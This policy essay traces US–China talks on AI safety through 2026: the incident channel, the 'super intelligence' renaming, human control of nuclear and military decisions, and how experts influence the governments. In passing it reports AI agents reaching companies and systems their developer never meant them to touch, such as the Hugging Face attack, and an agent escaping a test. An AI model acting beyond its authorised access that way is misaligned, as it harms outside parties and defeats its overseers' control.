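Suppose two governments rate the severity of an incident from 0 to 100, and training must stop if the rating reaches a red line at 50. If one government rates an incident at 45 and the other at 55, only the second would demand a halt. If the required response instead goes up a level at 20, 40, 60 and 80, both ratings fall in the same level and the governments agree on the response. But ratings of 55 and 65, which were both over the red line, now fall in different levels. Response levels would give the governments more boundaries to argue about, but each argument would be over a smaller difference in the required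 response.

Schelling's old argument about gas warfare, however, supports red lines. He argued that enemies in a war find it easier to use no gas than to use only some, because a partial limit leaves open how much is allowed. Similarly, a government under pressure could find reasons to put an incident one level lower. A fixed line may therefore be better where any breach is serious, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons, while response levels suit dangers that come in degrees, such as how much help a model gives a hacker.

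Some of Liu's examples would be harder to settle than others. An agreement on dangerous autonomy would only describe systems, while one on incidents would require governments to share information. An agreement on when to stop training could make a company lose its lead. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump said after the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". China asks developers in its third framework to check safety during training, but The Indian Express notes that the framework is only guidance.

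Even the word "incident" means different things in the two countries. A Chinese standard described by Concordia AI grades AI incidents by the importance of the services or data affected, the business loss and the social harm. Its most serious level includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. Americans would seldom call that an AI safety incident, particularly if the model had done what its user asked. An agent that escaped from a test but did little damage would alarm a safety researcher, yet it might rate low on the Chinese scale.

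Liu would not require either country to share its core technology or model parameters. But he wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, since many of their best models are closed. Chinese nuclear experts likewise said that the stronger country had a duty to be open. The argument is weaker for AI, because the leading American companies already disclose more than their Chinese competitors. Americans have another reason for caution, because Liu's ministry has its own reasons for wanting to know more about American models. Two weeks earlier, the minister of state security had written that the advanced ones could threaten China's critical infrastructure.

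Liu may have developed the idea partly in unofficial talks. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* lists him among the Chinese experts in the dialogue that produced the glossaries. Haas told researchers to look for this sort of route, though so far it leads only to a think tank close to the state.

### A dialogue with two names

While Liu was asking for common terms, the two governments could not agree on a name for the technology. On 22 September Trump announced that his administration would rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. After the summit the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House also said the two leaders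 had agreed on the term.

China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects" the American choice of the term "super intelligence", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* notes that the ministry did not confirm Trump's claim that Xi seemed to like the new name. On 5 October CCTV still called the talks an artificial intelligence dialogue.

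Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds people at almost everything. Trump's order of 29 September applies the word to everything that American law already calls artificial intelligence, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. The legal definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people set, including programs that recommend films. In October 2025 Hinton, Bengio and many others called for a ban on developing superintelligence, which would cover all of these systems if read with the order's definition.

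The dispute has done little harm so far, because "SI incidents" in the American text and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one cover the same events. But the order also told Trump's science adviser to propose a legal definition and say whether it should change the existing one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the adviser had 60 days, which would end on 28 November. If Congress adopted a definition limited to the most advanced systems, American officials might think the channel covered fewer incidents while the Chinese still thought it covered them all.

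### Should definitions come first?

The two governments have often agreed on a phrase without agreeing on what it meant. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, both accepted "strategic stability" as an aim, but they define it differently, as the full title of CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* points out. The White House used the phrase again in September. Such wording lets leaders announce progress and keep talking, but it causes problems later if they discover in a crisis that each expected something different.

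MacCarthy and Schonander want the two countries to turn their general understanding of AI risks into more precise shared practices. In CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, says that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and rank them differently. Even with identical definitions, two officials could still disagree about whether loss of control deserves more attention than fraud.

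How precise the terms need to be depends on what the governments promise. The hotline of 1963 worked without an agreed definition of a crisis, since either leader could send a message whenever he thought it worthwhile. An AI channel could start the same way. But if the governments promise to report certain incidents, they need to agree on which ones, or each will suspect the other of hiding something.

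Even then, the two governments may not need to define "loss of control". Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested to VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country could trigger a notification. This rule would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, an American company, but not the break-in at the Australian portal. It would miss some dangerous events, but officials could apply it without deciding whether anyone had lost control. Triolo added that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other.

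Governments can also safely sign a vague text if they have somewhere to argue about it afterwards. The ABM Treaty set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials could privately raise doubts about each other's compliance. The commission gave both governments a way to pursue complaints without leaving the treaty, though it did not end the disputes over exotic defences or the Krasnoyarsk radar.

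## From expert meetings to official US–China talks on AI

R. David Edelman, who had worked on technology policy in Barack Obama's White House, spent seven years in Track II talks with Chinese experts on AI and national security, probably in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which first met in October 2019. In *From Geneva*, a Brookings interview published in July 2026, he discussed the prospects for new talks between the two governments and both countries' worry that AI will help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

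If so, the experts started more than four years before the officials, whose first meeting on AI took place in May 2024. That gave the experts time to influence their governments, but the officials could also have taken up the subject without them.

### Geneva, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American side and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese side. The US government said afterwards that it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese government said it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI.

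Neither complaint had much to do with loss of control. Kimmel, a former diplomat, writes that past efforts at such talks turned into energetic airings of grievances. Any agreement the experts had reached by then did not determine what their governments chose to discuss in public.

### The statement on nuclear weapons

The first substantive agreement came six months later, on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed at a summit in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Experts on AI and national security would certainly have approved of the statement, so it is a fair test of whether the unofficial talks had any influence.

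In 2022 the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a person "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly asked China and Russia to make a similar commitment. American experts may have shaped this policy at home, but since the American government already held it, their talks with Chinese experts could have made a difference mainly by persuading Beijing.

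Liu Chong, whose think tank is linked to the Ministry of State Security, could have reported to Beijing from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue that the Americans were serious. But American diplomats were also asking China directly, so Beijing did not need the experts to tell it what Washington wanted.

Between May and November 2024, China became willing to state jointly with the United States that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but its underlying view probably had not changed. The Communist Party insists on close political control of the armed forces and is unlikely to want software to launch its missiles. The statement also committed both leaders to little, since it included no inspections and required neither country to give up a weapon. Biden had two months left in office and good reason to want a result.

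The case for expert influence is therefore weak on the fourth question, whether interests alone explain the result. It would be stronger if an earlier memorandum from the unofficial talks contained similar wording, or if a Chinese official recalled that the talks had changed someone's mind. The experts may have had a smaller effect by helping to choose a subject narrow enough for the two governments to agree on.

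The governments did not hold another round of AI talks until September 2026, 28 months after Geneva. Experts were meeting more often than before during that gap, which counts against the idea that unofficial talks lead naturally to official ones. Concordia AI's dozen dialogues between China and the West all date from 2023 or later.

### Three summits in one year

In May 2026, Trump and Xi met in Beijing and announced that their governments would talk about AI safety. Few details followed over the summer. On 16 September, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" with China that weekend.

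The weekend's talks were mainly about trade. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry called the AI discussion the first under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

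Xi then came to Washington, and the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. The Chinese account put more weight on misuse. Stan (2026) reported in *‘Always under human control’* that Xi told Trump the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI.

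Bessent described a fuller agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. This covers much more than the 2024 statement, which was in writing. The new agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese version was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as reporting that Xi wanted the two countries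 to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control".

The understanding leaves open how human control would work in practice. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. A commander who approves 500 targets in a minute is involved in the decision, though he can hardly have considered each one. By late November neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

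Trump also said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed the 27th for the next round of a separate dialogue between officials, and were still settling the agenda and participants. It is unclear whether that round took place, who attended or what it produced.

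### Why the governments started talking

Trump and Xi announced the talks two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so the attack cannot explain the decision to talk. It may well explain the incident channel, which the Americans proposed that September. By then, fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the summit agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

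Haas would count this attack as a shock. No Chinese system was involved, but the agents had reached a company their developer never meant them to touch, and the next such company could be Chinese. A Chinese official who read about the attack could want a direct contact in Washington even without a theory of loss of control.

Two years earlier in Venice, the IDAIS scientists had already called for emergency preparedness. But as with the hotline of 1963, the leaders might have thought of the idea themselves.

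Companies may also have helped bring about the talks, but they wanted different things from China policy. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, wanted to sell to China, and its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, attended the Beijing and Washington summits. Anthropic wanted tighter export controls. Neither goal required an incident channel. Nvidia may have welcomed any dialogue because it would gain from friendlier relations, but the administration tightened chip restrictions in November while the dialogue continued. If Nvidia's lobbying had been the main reason for the talks, the company would probably have done better on chips.

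The leaders' wish for something to announce explains more. Trump and Xi had three summits between May and November, expected a fourth in December, and needed results from each. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the consultant George Chen says that both sides may want to start with farm trade, which he considers relatively easy compared with AI and chips. But an agreement to keep talking about AI is also easy, because it does not limit anyone's research. Kimmel suspects that both governments may have reasons to talk without acting, including the wish to look responsible.

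This explains why the governments announced something in September, but it explains less well why they chose an incident channel or why Bessent wanted to compare ways of testing models. Few voters follow model evaluations, but researchers in both countries had been developing them for years, and the IDAIS scientists had asked governments to require testing before release. The idea of comparing tests could have reached Bessent from American companies or government evaluators without any help from a Chinese scientist. That would still be expert influence, and it would resemble Adler's account, in which American experts first persuaded their own government.

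Trump is the most interesting example of someone who may have changed his mind. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Roytburg (2026) noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was rejecting them in public while officials discussed them in private. In November Trump said the technology might be "too super" and promised guardrails with Xi.

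In between, a growing number of technology outages had led Trump to replace the White House cyber director, and voters in both parties had shown in the midterm elections that they opposed unlimited growth in data centres. These are simpler explanations for his change than a scientific argument. His change was also incomplete. That same week, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, he called the technology "almost completely good" and said it had some bad elements that people had to watch.

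The 2026 talks do slightly better on the four questions than the 2024 statement. Experts shared a belief about the danger beforehand, and Bessent adopted some of their proposals. But there is no evidence of how the experts' ideas got from the unofficial talks to Bessent or He, or that an expert changed either man's mind. The two governments' interests explain the incident channel well, since neither wants a war over an accident. They explain the interest in common testing methods less well, so that is where a link to the experts would be most worth looking for.

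### How experts reach the leaders

Arms controllers in the 1960s had to persuade senators as well as presidents. The 2026 dialogue is not a treaty and did not need a Senate vote, so experts who wanted to influence it had to reach Trump, Bessent or their staff. In this respect Washington had become a little more like Moscow in 1968, where a few men could make such decisions.

AI companies have the most direct access to US officials. On 3 December members of Trump's AI task force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss the voluntary accord the companies had signed in September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and promised a process for checking that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways, as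 happened at Hugging Face. The meeting was about domestic rules, but a government that has discussed such failures with its own companies is better prepared to discuss them with China.

People also move between government and companies. Tarun Chhabra, who helped lead the American delegation in Geneva, later joined Anthropic. People who make such moves bring knowledge of what the Chinese side said, but they also give Beijing reason to wonder whose interests an American expert represents.

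Experts could also influence the official talks through Congress, though Congress has had little effect on them so far. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, reposted an essay about loss of control by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, and called for a pause in advanced AI development. Wang published the essay on 22 November, after the leaders had met in Shenzhen, so it cannot have influenced that meeting.

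Chinese experts reach their leaders mostly through institutions that the state controls. The Politburo, the party's top leadership, sometimes invites scholars to lecture at its study sessions. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, an AI researcher at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured at a session where Xi called for systems to warn of AI risks and respond to emergencies. Few American scientists address their country's whole leadership at once. But China's leaders choose the lecturer and the subject, so an invitation may show what they already wanted to hear.

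Standards committees and think tanks provide more regular access. For example, expert advice can become official guidance without a decision by Xi through the standards group that Wei Kai and Zhou Bowen help lead. It is less clear how such advice would reach He Lifeng, who mainly handles the economy. The Geneva meeting was between diplomats and security officials, whereas the 2026 dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. An expert with good contacts in the foreign ministry may have few on the trade team.

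Kimmel thinks both governments are still working out their positions and recruiting experts. He suggests that Washington ask the public for comments before the talks, as it did when it set up a board of trade with China. For example, it could ask which safety efforts would fail without the other government, or what early signs of danger people see in the newest open-weight models. This would help experts who do not know anyone at the Treasury, though a published comment is easy to ignore. At a Brookings event in October, experts also discussed practical ways to run the dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

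### What former negotiators expect

Kimmel's poll helps explain why officials may discount what experts bring them. The former negotiators had served in official dialogues under Obama, Trump or Biden. They and the participants in unofficial talks rated the feasibility and value of each of the 12 topics from 1 to 5. Feasibility meant the chance that talks between the governments would lead to meaningful progress, given all the ways such talks fail. Value meant how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

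The negotiators were the more pessimistic group, and nuclear risk was one of only two topics to which they gave a better than even chance. The other group also thought the topics more urgent. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics came out near the top:

- AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- dangers from non-state actors
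- a return to talks on nuclear risk

The first three concern people both governments want to stop. None of the four would require either country to slow its AI development.

The negotiators had seen many dialogues fail. China suspended several in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In 2015 the two governments promised not to support the theft of trade secrets with the intent of helping their companies, but neither trusted the other to judge intent. An incident channel will face the same problem if one country says its AI agent caused damage by accident.

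A channel can also go unused. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. VOA quotes Paul Triolo as saying that an AI channel would probably need its own technical staff. That might help, because engineers who already know each other could compare logs while their ministers refuse to speak, though the ministers would first have to allow it.

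An example with invented numbers shows why the negotiators' pessimism matters even for a government willing to try several topics. Suppose it opens four working groups, each with a 40 per cent chance of success. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87 per cent. Now suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a crisis, such as a quarrel over Taiwan, that ends all four. For each group's overall chance to stay at 40 per cent, its chance without a crisis must be about 57 per cent. The chance that at least one works is then 0.7 × (1 − 0.43⁴), or about 68 per cent. Adding more groups could never raise it above 70 per cent, because the same crisis would end them too.

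Kimmel is also sceptical of ambitious deals because he thinks China may see them as a hidden way to contain it and is reluctant to accept the openness and restraint that arms control needs. Under one such proposal, Plan A, the two countries would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029.

The negotiators' confidence in nuclear talks has some support. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won" and agreed to discuss reducing nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). But the same report calls three-way negotiations unfair and unrealistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than the other two. For some time, the three leaders may get no further than this agreement to talk.

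### Objections in Washington and Beijing

American critics of the talks accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one to copy some of its abilities cheaply. The complaint is partly commercial, but it also concerns safety, because a copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. The critics also say that Beijing was slow to enforce earlier promises on cyber theft and trade, and that China has a reason to drag out negotiations while it catches up.

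American officials who support the talks also want to keep their country's lead in AI. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that this lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, supported dialogue in September but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance".

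According to Xinhua, China's foreign ministry said on 28 September that it would keep talking to the United States about AI but wanted the United Nations to play the central role in governing it. That UN role is more or less what Kratsios fears. A private channel with Washington does not conflict with it, but joint US–China rules might, since other countries would have had no part in writing them.

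Chinese state media have complained that the United States confuses AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. American officials have described their aims in much the same way.

The timing of American policy strengthened this suspicion. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. A Chinese negotiator who heard Bessent describe shared risks therefore knew that the Treasury had just helped to limit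 China's computing power. Even if the restrictions were justified, they gave the negotiator a reason to doubt his talk of safety.

Kimmel accepts some of the American critics' points but argues that they do not count against cooperation where interests overlap. He would keep export controls out of the safety dialogue and leave them to economic talks. That separation became harder once the AI dialogue began inside the trade negotiations, with the same two men in charge of both. The arrangement puts AI on the agenda of powerful officials, and one government could perhaps offer a concession on trade in return for one on safety. But a quarrel over chips or tariffs could also stop the AI talks, as arms sales to Taiwan stopped the nuclear talks in 2024.

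### Learning about a rival

A government can learn from talks even if it expects no agreement. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and build some confidence. He also thought that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that was possible given the two countries' relationship. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

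This is the best answer to the critics because it does not depend on trusting China. An American official who learns which failures worry Chinese engineers, and who in Beijing would handle an emergency, is better off even if China concedes nothing. The official can also compare what Chinese officials say with how Chinese companies behave. If Chinese officials describe strict tests before release, Americans can test the open-weight models released afterwards.

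Some Americans object to the talks because a Chinese official could use them to learn where American safeguards are weak. The two sides can reduce this danger by exchanging methods before results, since it is usually safer to explain how one tests a model for cyberattacks than to hand over the attacks that worked.

Learning about a rival is also useful only if someone acts on what is learned. American officials came away from the nuclear dialogue with a list of misperceptions that their leaders had little interest in correcting. Bessent and He took part in the AI dialogue themselves, so they do not depend on experts to relay its lessons. But neither man is an AI specialist, and they will need experts to tell them whether the other side's answers make technical sense.
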